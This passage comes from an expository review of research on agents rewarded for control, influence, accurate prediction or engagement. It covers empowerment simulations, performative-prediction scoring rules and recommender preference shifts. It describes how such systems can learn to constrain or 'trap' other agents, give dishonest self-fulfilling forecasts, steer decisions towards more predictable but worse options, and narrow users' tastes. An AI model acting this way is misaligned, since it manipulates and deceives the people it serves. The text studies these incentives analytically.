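Lucas and Precup also gave their agent a choice between a room where it could move freely and a room where every action led to a random place. It headed for the random room, where it had no control. A reward for plasticity would likewise reverse the ranking of the four people at the buttons. The person who picks at random and the person with private reasons would each give the robot up to 2 bits of reward per round. The other two would give it none, since the robot could already foresee everything they might do.

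### What follows for two agents

If two agents observe only each other, the theorem limits their combined influence, because each one's plasticity is the other's empowerment. If the robot has 20 bits of influence over the person in ten rounds, she has none over the robot in those rounds. Well below the limit, the robot can gain influence over her without reducing hers, and two agents that ignore each other can both gain influence by starting to attend to each other, so the theorem does not imply that every gain in control comes at someone else's expense.

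Plasticity also has no bearing on whether influence is good for the person. A dancer who follows every lead and a prisoner who follows every order can have the same plasticity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about a person's own influence. In their example, a person has one of two goals, and an interface delivers the one she pursues nine times in ten. A second interface swaps the two results but is otherwise identical, so she never gets the one she wants. In both cases, the outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about her goal.

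The amount of information also doesn't show what an agent is aiming at. A robot that shows random numbers to an obedient person for no purpose has 20 bits of influence over ten rounds. A robot that always shows a two because its designer wants button two pressed succeeds every time, but it has zero influence by this measure because its signal never varies.

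## What do control-seeking agents do about unpredictable others in simulations?

The theory gives an agent a reason to reduce another agent's unpredictability, which it could do in several ways. Agents have responded in five ways in simulations and in one experiment with real robot arms.

| Response | What the agent does | Where the behaviour came from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Stays where the other agent can't affect it | Emerged from a reward for control |
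| Model | Learns to foresee what the other agent will do | Designers built in the model |
| Constrain | Limits what the other agent can do | Emerged in one study, rewarded directly in another |
| Stabilize | Gets the other agent to keep to one strategy or a few | Emerged in part from a task reward, rewarded directly in a later study |
| Make responsive | Gets the other agent to react reliably to it | Rewarded directly |

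The last column affects how much we can learn from each study. If a behaviour emerges from a general reward, it is evidence about what that reward leads to. If designers add a reward for the behaviour itself, the experiment can only show that an agent can learn it and what happens when it does.

### Avoiding the unpredictable agent

Salge and colleagues simulated two disc-shaped agents on a flat plane. At each time step, an agent could turn by up to 45 degrees before accelerating in the direction it faced, and agents that collided bounced apart. The first agent headed north-east, towards the second. The three versions of the second agent respectively turned at random at every step, moved in a straight line, and stayed still.

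The first agent's empowerment was calculated over four steps. With five possible turns at each step, there are 625 action sequences, and each was simulated ten times. The sensor registered the first agent's own position and velocity at the end of the sequence. The same sequence could end in different places when the random agent was nearby, but always ended in the same place with either of the other two.

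The first agent's empowerment dropped substantially wherever a collision with the random agent was possible but not certain. It dropped much less on a collision course with the straight-moving agent, and only slightly near the fixed one. When the two agents overlapped at the start, empowerment could rise, because the bounce gave the first agent extra speed and let it reach more places.

Salge and colleagues then let the first agent choose whichever turn led to the highest empowerment. Only three of its paths ended in a collision with the random agent, but most ran into the straight-moving one. For the fixed agent they published only the empowerment map, and on that map the first agent has little reason to swerve.

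The avoidance was emergent, since the reward had no term for collisions. It also depended on the physics. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent would avoid all collisions if they could break its motors. The first agent had few alternatives in this set-up. It could not learn, and it could not make the random agent more regular, because the random agent chose its turns regardless of what the first agent did.

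Keeping apart can also benefit both agents. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, calculated how much information two agents' actions together carry into their joint position in a narrow corridor. Each agent can step left, step right or stay, and they can't share a cell. If they start side by side, the total is 2.5 bits when they act independently and 2.58 bits when they coordinate. If they start with two empty cells between them, it is 3.17 bits either way. In this example, distance helps them far more than coordination. The calculation covers a single step and involves no learning, but Capdepuy and his colleagues expected agents that maximize empowerment either to coordinate spontaneously or to move to places where they don't interfere with each other.

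An earlier simulation also rewarded control but had the opposite outcome. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, placed 1,000 agents on a 100-by-100 grid. Each agent sensed only how many others were in the 7-by-7 square around it. The agents moved at random at first, then towards the counts that had so far been associated with the most empowerment. They formed dense clusters, some surrounded by a ring of agents, but these structures eventually dissolved and others formed.

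The difference in sensors probably explains much of the difference in behaviour. Salge's agent sensed its own position, which others could disturb. An agent that senses only its neighbours reads zero wherever it moves in empty space, so it has no control there. A related experiment in the same 2007 study varied the number of randomly moving agents on a grid. Control was highest at an intermediate density, because an agent had little to sense when few others were around and could hardly move when the grid was packed.

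### Modelling the other agent

Avoiding unpredictable agents may be short-sighted. Salge and colleagues speculated, but did not test, that meeting an unpredictable agent reduces control in the short term but could increase it in later meetings, because the first agent would have learned a better model of the other. They imagined a robot on Oxford Street at the busiest shopping hour, which could pass closer to people whose movements it understood.

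The 2007 study by Capdepuy and colleagues measured how information about another agent affects an agent's control. Two agents with bodies of various shapes moved on a small grid, and each sensed its own position and up to six bits about the other's. Control rose with every extra bit when their bodies could collide, but the extra bits made no difference when they could pass through each other. All the values were below 0.02 bits, partly because the measure did not account for agents choosing their actions based on what they sensed.

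An agent with an ordinary task provides a stronger test of modelling. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), two robot arms played air hockey, with one shooting the puck and the other trying to block it. After each shot, the striker changed its aim based on where the blocker had ended up. The blocker could not see where the striker was aiming, so it used one neural network to estimate the striker's next strategy from the previous round and another to choose its own movements from that estimate.

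A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots. One that learned without a model of the striker specialized in half of the table and stopped 44%. A blocker with the model stopped 91% of its last 100 shots. Xie and colleagues also tested a version that had learned to predict the striker but not to influence it. Its opponent was one expert human, who aimed away from the last block as the robot striker had done. It stopped 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 without the model.

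The experiment shows that modelling can recover much of what an agent loses to a changing opponent, at least if the opponent follows a rule the agent can learn. It doesn't show that an agent would choose modelling over other responses, because the designers built the model into the blocker.

### Constraining the other agent

Shah and colleagues gave two simulated agents a pendulum each and joined the tips with an elastic tendon. Each agent could apply a limited torque to its own pendulum's hinge and sense only that pendulum's angle. A pendulum balanced upright offers a lot of control, because a small push decides which way it falls.

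When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, which pulled on the tendon and kept the weaker agent's pendulum from rising. When the two were about equally strong, both pendulums could rise together, but each agent generally had less control than when one dominated. Neither pendulum reached the top if both agents were too weak.

Nobody rewarded the stronger agent for holding the weaker one down, so this behavior was emergent, but it is less clear whether the stronger agent gained from it. One agent dominated only when it had much more torque, and more torque raises control whatever the other pendulum does. Holding the weaker agent down could be a means to greater control or a side effect of standing upright while tied to it. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the stronger agent's torque fixed and comparing how much control it has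 when the other pendulum is up and when it is down. As in the trolley example, any gain would come from limiting what the weaker agent can do, not from making its habits more regular.

The result for the weaker agent reversed when Shah and colleagues had the other agent maximize the weaker agent's control instead of its own. The weaker agent then reached the upright position in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

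Other researchers have directly rewarded agents for constraining others. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou et al., 2018) describes work by Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, who wanted a better video-game adversary. The adversary's objective was to raise its own empowerment, lower the player's and increase its influence over the player's next state. Agents with this last aim mostly stayed near the player. The agents calculated these quantities from the known rules of simple grid worlds, so they could not learn how a particular player behaved.

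### Does control breed conformity?

A second simulation by Shah and colleagues is evidence that control-seeking agents do not always make everyone around them alike. It used a standard model of flocking, in which agents move at a constant speed and tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. In this version, each of the 125 agents could also steer, and its sensor registered only its own heading.

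Without the control objective, the flock soon moved in a single direction, and the agents' average control declined steadily as it did. When every agent maximized its own control, average control stayed substantially higher, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions and never settled on a common one. An agent surrounded by aligned neighbours has little control over its own heading, so an agent that seeks control has a reason to resist the group.

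The agents started with headings spread evenly in all directions, and most ended up close to one of two headings. If there were eight equally common headings at the start, an agent's heading would have an entropy of 3 bits, compared with 1 bit for two. The control objective left headings more varied than ordinary flocking would have, but less varied than they were at the start.

The agents were also equals with the same objective. In a separate flock of 100, Shah and colleagues made one agent the leader and had the other 99 maximize its control. The 99 aligned with one another, while the leader moved in the opposite direction and gained control. Conformity can thus increase one agent's control even though it reduces everyone else's. But the researchers gave the other agents this objective, so the result doesn't show that a leader would bring about such conformity by itself.

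A different sensor can also change the result. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with one by Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in which each agent tried to maximize the number of distinct views it could have in the future. That objective is close to empowerment, but those agents stayed together and aligned. If such similar objectives can produce opposite behaviour, neither result supports a general rule about control and conformity.

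### Stabilizing the other agent

Xie and colleagues found that an agent with only a task reward could learn to keep its partner within a narrow range of behaviour. In one of their simulations, an agent had to get close to a target it could not see. The target sat on a circle and moved one step between rounds. It moved clockwise if the agent had ended the last round inside the circle and anticlockwise if outside. The agent always started nearer to some parts of the circle than to others.

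When Xie and colleagues trained an agent to maximize its reward in each round separately, it learned to predict where the target, another agent, would be and go there. When they trained it to maximize its total reward over many rounds, it learned to stop slightly short of the target or go slightly past it. The target then moved back and forth near the agent's starting point. They describe this as trapping the other agent. The reward included no term for influence, so the behaviour came from the longer horizon.

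The effect also appeared in air hockey, though less strongly. The blocker received a bonus for blocking shots on the left. When the blocker was trained for long-term reward, the striker aimed left 41% of the time and the blocker's reward averaged 1.15 per round. When the blocker was trained for each round's reward, the striker's shots were spread evenly over left, middle and right, and the blocker's reward averaged 1.0.

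Trapping the target helped the agent because a nearby target is quicker to reach. It also made the target's behaviour less varied, but the target followed a fixed rule, so the agent could already predict it anywhere on the circle. The experiment shows that a long-horizon task reward can lead an agent to narrow another's behaviour, but not that the agent did so to make the other predictable.

The agent could still trap the target when the target moved somewhat randomly. Xie and colleagues randomly varied the size of the target's steps, with a standard deviation up to the size of the average step. The agent's final score fell from −0.72 to about −1.7, still well above the −5.0 of an agent with no model of the target. The agent had more trouble when the target's moves depended on a long history, and with a history of eleven rounds it did little better than the agent without a model.

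A year later, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, rewarded stability directly. They argued that an agent learns slowly when its partner keeps changing, so it may do better to settle the partner first and then learn how to respond. Their reward was:

R_total = (1 − β) · R_task + β · R_stable, where R_stable = −d(zʲ, zʲ⁻¹)

Here zʲ is the agent's estimate of its partner's strategy in round j, and d is the distance between two strategies. In most of the tasks, strategies fell into separate categories, so the agent lost one point if its partner's strategy seemed to have changed since the last round and none otherwise. The weight β sets how much stability counts and was normally 0.5.

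The experiments used seven simulated tasks. Four were versions of the hidden target on a circle, but here the target stayed in place if the agent ended the round outside the circle. In a driving task, the agent had to overtake another car. If the agent moved into the left lane early enough, the other driver would move to the right next time. Otherwise, the other driver would cut into the lane the agent had last used. In another task, a robot arm had to reach for one of three goals, chosen by its partner, and the partner kept the same goal if the arm finished high above the table. In the last task, a speaker sent the agent messages about where to go, and kept the same code only if the agent made a detour to pass nearby.

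The agent learned to stabilize its partner in all seven tasks. It earned about as much task reward as a comparison agent that could see the partner's true strategy, and more in the speaker task. In the driving task, it was the only learning method to avoid every collision without seeing the other driver's strategy. Wang and colleagues also varied β in one of the circle tasks. The agent learned to stabilize its partner once β reached 0.4, and its task reward was highest between 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.8, it focused too little on the task.

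The comparison agent's behaviour fits the earlier result that better observation can replace influence. In the circle task with three possible positions and in the robot-arm task, the agent that could see its partner's strategy did as well without needing to stabilize it. The speaker task was different because the agent knew which code the speaker was using but still had to learn what the code meant, and the code kept changing.

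In the speaker task, an agent without a stability reward did not learn to keep the speaker stable, although doing so would have raised its task reward in the long run. Wang and colleagues trained this agent with the method of Xie and colleagues. After about 1,250 rounds it began to stabilize the speaker, but it stopped because this initially lowered its task reward. With the stability reward, the agent learned to stabilize the speaker after about 250 rounds and went on to learn the code.

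Stabilizing the partner costs the agent nothing in the long run if it can hold the partner at a strategy z* that is at least as good for the agent as any other:

V(z*) ≥ V(z) for every strategy z

V(z) is the most task reward the agent can expect when its partner uses strategy z. Under the general argument about control, some fixed behaviour is always at least as good as random behaviour. This condition also requires that the agent be able to keep the partner at the right fixed behaviour. The condition was easy to meet in most of the tasks because all of the partner's strategies were equally good for the agent. It also doesn't account for the partner's own interests, and the partners here were scripts, which have none. Wang and colleagues thought that stabilizing people's strategies could help robots learn much faster, but left open how a robot should do it.

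The most direct test of whether control-seeking agents train others into regular habits would be to reward an agent for control and let it change its partner's habits. Neither experiment does this. Xie and colleagues used a task reward, and Wang and colleagues rewarded regularity directly.

### Making the other agent responsive

Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for changing what others do. At each step, the agent considers the other actions it could have taken and how another agent would have reacted to each. Its influence reward is the difference between two probability distributions, the other agent's behaviour given the action actually taken and its behaviour averaged over the alternatives:

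influence = Σ p(b|a) log₂ [p(b|a) / p(b)]

In the example with the screen and four buttons, an obedient person who sees a two is certain to press button two, compared with a one in four chance on average. The robot's influence reward for showing the two would be log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Averaged over the agent's actions, the reward equals I(A;B), the other agent's responsiveness. (Jaques and colleagues add up the reward over all the other agents and combine it with the ordinary reward from the game.)

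*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested agents rewarded for influencing other agents' actions in two games about shared resources. Agents earned points by collecting apples, and the group did best if its members didn't take every apple they could. In *Cleanup*, someone also had to clean a river. Groups with influence-seeking agents collected more apples in total than groups without them. In one run of *Cleanup*, the only agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple. Others that could not see the apple learned to treat its movements as a sign that one was there. The agent gained influence over them by making its own behaviour easier to interpret.

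In a second experiment, the agents could also send each other messages. The influence reward applied only to the messages, and the listeners' actions earned only apples, so listeners had no reason to react to a message unless it helped them get apples. They reacted selectively, with influence above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Across 100 training conditions, the agents that others influenced most also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in the other game, *Harvest*.

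The benefit to listeners depended on the set-up. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's actions may influence others in uncooperative ways. They also note that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable messages would lose its influence, which may not hold for a single encounter. Their listeners could ignore a message without penalty and had many rounds to learn which messages were worth following.

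An agent earns this reward only if it keeps varying its actions, even after it has found the best one. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by rewarding potential influence. It measures this as transfer empowerment, the most information that one agent's action could carry into the other's next action. A speaker can then earn the reward while sending the same message every time, as long as a different message would change the listener's response. An earlier version, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), also proposed a reward for what all the agents can jointly control, which takes less computation in large groups.

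In the 2022 experiments, a speaker that knew the target had to direct a listener to it. The simple task had three coloured landmarks and three symbols, so each symbol could stand for a colour. The challenging task had six unmarked landmarks and only five symbols, which favoured directions such as "left" over names. The hard task added obstacles and hid the landmarks from the listener. The table gives the listener's average distance from the target after training (lower is better) and its collision rate in the hard task.

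| Reward | Simple | Challenging | Hard | Collisions (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| Task and actual influence | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| Task and potential influence | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

The reward for potential influence worsened performance in the simple task, made little difference in the challenging one and helped in the hard one, where the listener depended most on the speaker. The poor results for actual influence may partly reflect the training method, since those agents learned separately while the others shared information during training. Van der Heiden and colleagues also fixed the speaker's symbol and watched the listener, which showed that the reward for potential influence had given the speaker nearly perfect control over the listener's actions.

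The speaker did not achieve this alone, because the training method adjusted the listener directly to make it more responsive. That makes sense for a team that one designer trains as a whole, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent could make an independent partner, such as a person, equally responsive. The experiments by Jaques and colleagues come closer to that case, because most of the listeners learned from their own rewards.

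Later work has extended influence rewards from other agents' actions to their states. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a reward for an agent's causal effect on its teammates' next states. The stated aim is cooperation, but the paper also describes the reward as a way for an agent to "take control of other interested agents."

Some work on empowerment also studies language models, but with different aims. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures such agents' capability by estimating how much their actions influence their environment, while *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a person's text. Neither aim requires rewarding a language model for its own control and pairing it with a partner it can't predict, so the evidence on how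 control-seeking agents treat such partners still comes from much simpler systems.

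## Do systems rewarded for accurate prediction have the same incentive?

The agents in those simulations earned rewards for control, influence or completing a task. Many AI systems instead learn to predict, and they earn more reward when outcomes are more certain. A system whose predictions can change what people do can therefore gain by making people more predictable, as long as its training gives it credit for the change.

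### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule gives a forecast a numerical score based on the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If it gives rain a 90% chance, it scores log₂ 0.9, or −0.15 bits, when it rains, and log₂ 0.1, or −3.32 bits, when it doesn't. The best possible score is 0. Developers train large language models by applying the same rule to their predictions of the next piece of text.

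Let q be the true probabilities of the outcomes and p the forecast. The expected score is:

Σ q log₂ p = −H(q) − D(q‖p)

D(q‖p) measures how far the forecast is from the truth. It is zero for a correct forecast and positive for any other. If the forecaster can't affect the outcome, H(q) is fixed, so the forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

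An honest, well-informed forecaster therefore has an expected score of −H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of the outcome. That is −1 bit for a fair coin and −0.47 bits for an event with a 90% chance. Greater skill cannot raise the expected score on a fair coin, but a forecaster that could bias the coin would score better.

Researchers call a prediction "performative" when it changes the outcome it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance performs an act, such as making a promise.

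### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts a run with probability p, the actual probability becomes:

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

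A forecast is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table gives these three forecasts and two others.

| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected score, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.43 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.47 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.97 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.47 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.36 |

All three self-fulfilling forecasts are honest, but the middle one scores half a bit less than the others. The other two score the same, even though the bank probably survives under one and probably fails under the other. Oesterheld and his colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a self-fulfilling forecast that lies between two others never scores best. An asymmetric rule could favour 10% over 90%, but its designer would have to know in advance which outcome was better.

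The AI scores best by forecasting a run at about 97%, which is dishonest because that forecast makes a run 94% likely. Forecasts at the high end score better than those at the low end in this example because the AI can raise the chance of a run to about 95% but can't lower it below about 8%.

Exaggeration raises the score because, for a fixed outcome, the score peaks at the honest forecast and is nearly flat around that peak. A small exaggeration therefore barely reduces accuracy, but it shifts the outcome by an amount roughly proportional to its size. Moving the forecast from 90% to 91% raises the chance of a run to 90.6% and the score from −0.47 to −0.45. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild smoothness conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

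For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. Such a rule would still favour a forecast of 10% or 90% over one of 60%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast that close to honest.

### Steering a decision towards the predictable option

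One way to avoid the problem is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each available action. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, the correct answer for each action doesn't depend on the forecast. But the forecaster can still influence which action people choose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster that falsely predicts a terrible jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict. Drivers take another road, where its forecasts are accurate, and nobody learns that the first forecast was wrong.

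*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example in which a decision-maker uses a forecaster to choose between two plans, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. If the forecaster is honest, she chooses the first plan and the forecaster's expected score is −1 bit. If it claims that the first plan has only a 20% chance, she chooses the second. This halves her chance of success but raises the forecaster's expected score to −0.81 bits, because the second plan's outcome is easier to predict.

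Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much it beats the others. An easier question raises everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the decision-maker towards one. Boeken and his colleagues instead remove the entropy term and score only D(q‖p), the forecast's distance from the truth. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would then all get the same perfect score. This removes the incentive to make the outcome more certain, but it gives the AI no reason to choose the forecast that keeps the bank safe. The method also has to estimate the entropy, which requires several outcomes under the same conditions, and a single bank run provides only one.

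### Which kinds of training create the incentive?

Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks. It publishes the same forecast for each, records the share that suffer runs, and uses that share as its next forecast. If it starts at 50%, then 47.6% of the banks suffer runs, and that becomes the next forecast. The forecasts keep falling and settle at 10%. If it starts at 70%, they rise and settle at 90%.

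*Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the term, calls a model stable if refitting it to the data it has generated leaves it unchanged. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-fulfilling. At each step, the newspaper fits its forecast to data already collected and treats those outcomes as fixed, without considering which forecast would have made outcomes easier to predict.

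Runs nevertheless became more predictable in both cases. When the forecast started at 50%, their entropy fell from almost 1 bit to 0.47 bits. This happened without any incentive to make runs predictable, and it depends on how readers react. If the chance of a run were instead 10 percentage points plus four fifths of the forecast, refitting would always lead to 50%, where the outcome is least certain. A forecaster that accounted for its influence would forecast about 96% or 4% and score −0.66 bits instead of −1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some problems the only stable point has the worst score.

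The incentive arises when training adjusts the model based partly on how its forecasts change the outcome. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that most improves its score. The calculation of that direction can treat the outcome as fixed or include the forecast's effect on it.

Hudson compared the two in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a simulated decision-maker relied on a model's forecasts. When the calculation included the decision, the model became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Removing the decision from the calculation reduced the manipulation a model had already learned, and one version of the competition between forecasters reduced it further.

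Leaving influence out of the gradient doesn't guarantee safety. Hudson lists other ways the same behaviour could arise:

- A model might search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets might keep whichever models score best, including those that score well through influence.
- A model trained only on past events might start to use its influence once it can affect the events it predicts.
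- Developers might train powerful models by some method other than gradient descent.

Hudson also repeats a warning about the worst case from earlier work: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one."

### Evidence from trained models

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes several lines of reasoning about a question, and training favours those whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcome. If the outcome is settled before the model forecasts it, this training cannot reward the model for influencing it.

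*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues for much larger training efforts and for live tests on unresolved questions. Live tests could create the selection pressure Hudson describes if developers published influential forecasts and kept the models that scored best. The paper names self-fulfilling forecasts as a risk, giving the example of an AI whose prediction of a recession alarms investors. It calls for research but does not report a case.

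*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) comes closer to a measured example. Fine-tuning a language model on a record of its own behaviour taught it to make some narrow predictions about itself, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting. The same network produces both the predictions and the behaviour, so training the predictions may have changed the behaviour as a side effect. The result would be evidence for the incentive only if the behaviour also became more regular, and did so because regularity raised the score.

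Companies may also have a financial reason to use predictions to influence people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms whose predictions have enough influence can steer populations towards more profitable outcomes. For example, a recommender system that predicts clicks also chooses what people see.

### Agents that avoid surprise

Some agents act on the world directly and earn reward for predicting what they will encounter. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) describes one such agent. It keeps a running model of the states it has visited in the current episode, and its reward for each new state is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that state. This is the logarithmic score again, except that the forecaster can now move around and change its environment. Maximizing the reward pushes down the entropy of the agent's states.

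The agent learned useful behaviour in worlds that kept disrupting it. In *Tetris*, where falling blocks pile up unless the player clears them, it played almost perfectly without any reward from the game. In the shooting game *Doom*, it learned to dodge fireballs. In a maze with pursuing enemies, it learned to look for the door to a room they could not enter, although the search exposed it to more surprise at first. It learned this only when given an added bonus for exploration. Its responses to other agents in *Doom* and the maze resemble the avoidance that Salge and colleagues found in their empowerment-driven agent.

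An agent that minimizes surprise and one that maximizes empowerment both lose reward when noise reaches their sensors. But empowerment rises with the variety that the agent's own actions can produce, whereas an agent that minimizes surprise does best when its sensor reading has zero entropy. The table compares the two objectives, in bits, for the earlier lamp and door examples. The robot's sensor registers only the lamp in the first example, and only which side of the door the robot is on in the second.

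| Situation | Lowest entropy the robot can achieve | Robot's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp, and the person never flips her switch | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp, and she flips it half the time | 1 | 0 |
| Broken lamp that never lights | 0 | 0 |
| Clear doorway | 0 | 1 |
| Doorway that a person blocks half the time | 0 | 0.32 |
| Doorway that a person always blocks | 0 | 0 |

A robot that minimizes surprise does as well with a broken lamp as with one it controls. It also has no reason to clear the doorway, since it can stay where it is. If its sensor registers which of four buttons a person presses, and it keeps repeating one signal, it does equally well with someone who always presses the same button and someone who obeys its signals. An empowerment-maximizing robot with the same sensor gains only from the person who obeys.

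### The dark-room objection

The same feature underlies an objection to active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. The theory holds that living things act to keep their sensations in line with an internal model, which reduces surprise. The objection is that people would then find a dark, quiet room and stay there, but they don't. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, discusses a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must serve purposes beyond reducing surprise.

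Friston and his colleagues reply that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes H[S], the entropy of an agent's states, from H[S|m], the long-run surprise of those states given the agent's model m. A person's model includes expectations of food, warmth and light, so a long stay in a dark room would be very surprising. People who enter a dark room turn on the light, which also lets them see what is in it.

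Berseth and his colleagues showed how a model can supply a goal in this way. When they started their *Tetris* agent's model with a picture of a particular arrangement of blocks, the agent stacked blocks to reproduce it. They acknowledge that without such a starting point, their agent may show only trivial behaviour in a world where nothing happens by itself.

Active inference also contrasts less with empowerment, since it rewards gaining information as well as meeting expectations. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, discusses an earlier claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference where every plan carries the same risk of departing from what the agent prefers to observe.

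The reply to the dark-room objection implies that an agent's treatment of other people depends on what it expects of them. An agent that expects people to be lively would be surprised if they always behaved the same way, so it would have a reason to encourage them to vary their behavior, while an agent that expects obedience would have a reason to make people obey.

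## Does training for engagement or approval reward making users predictable?

Many recommender systems learn to earn clicks or viewing time, and some chat assistants learn to earn their users' approval. These rewards don't measure predictability, but Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a reward for clicks still favours making users predictable. The way to maximize clicks, he wrote, is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because a more predictable user clicks on more of what the system shows her. He thought people with extreme political views were especially predictable, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of maximizing clicks.

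The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes this passage and grants that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way, but gives reasons to doubt that the systems of the time did. Changing people's tastes is hard, so the gain might be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. A system can also get more clicks without changing a user's tastes, by introducing her to a channel she had never heard of. And if extreme content gets clicks straight away, a system may show it even if it doesn't make people more predictable.

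### One slot and a user who always picks something

Suppose a video app offers cooking, sport and news. On each visit, it recommends one video and the user watches one. The app scores a hit if they match. She wants cooking 40% of the time, sport 30% and news 30%, and the app can't tell which she wants today. It does best by always recommending cooking, which gives it a hit rate of 40%. If her tastes were 80% cooking, 10% sport and 10% news, the same recommendation would give it a hit rate of 80%, and the entropy of her choice would be 0.92 bits instead of 1.57.

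Russell's logic therefore holds in this example, although the hit rate depends on the share of her favourite type and not directly on entropy. If she split her visits evenly between cooking and sport, her choice would have 1 bit of entropy and the app's hit rate would be 50%. If she split them 60/20/20 among three types, her choice would have more entropy, at 1.37 bits, but the hit rate would rise to 60%.

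The incentive also shrinks if the app has more slots. With two slots, the app can reach a hit rate of 70% if her tastes are split 40/30/30 and 90% if they are split 80/10/10. With three slots, it can reach 100% in both cases. As with the robot's camera, better information also removes the incentive. If the time of day revealed what she wanted, one slot would always be enough. Real feeds show many items and use a lot of information about each visit, so they probably have less to gain from narrowing someone's tastes than this app does.

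Changing her tastes may also reduce hits at first. Suppose the app could turn 40/30/30 into 80/10/10 by recommending ten videos that she won't watch. It would lose four expected hits, then gain 0.4 per later visit, so it would need ten more visits to recover the loss. An app trained only for the next hit would never do this, but one trained for total hits over thirty visits would, because the expected total would be 16 instead of 12.

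### A user who can leave

The example assumes that she always watches something. Suppose instead that she either clicks on the recommended video or closes the app.

| Chance that she clicks | Entropy of her response, in bits | Expected clicks in 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 90 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 |

A reward for clicks favours regular behaviour only where regularity brings more clicks, so it favours predictable engagement rather than predictability in general. A user who never clicks is as predictable as one who always clicks, but she earns the app no reward. If a user clicks one time in ten, the app gains by getting her to click half the time, which makes her less predictable.

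Russell's argument is therefore strongest for people who already use a service heavily and divide their attention among several kinds of content. For people close to leaving, the same reward favours getting them interested in anything at all.

### A simulation with predictable regions

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues tested whether a recommender would learn to change its users in this way. They used simulated users because they needed to know each user's true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people.

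In their model, preferences and items of content are both directions on a circle, like compass bearings. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. At each step the recommender chooses a feed, which is a mix of items centred on one of six directions, and the user picks one item from it. Her chance of picking item x is:

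P(x) ∝ s(x) · e^(β cos θ)

Here s(x) is the item's share of the feed, θ is the angle between the item and her preferences, and β measures how reliably she picks what suits her. If β were 0, she would pick at random from the feed.

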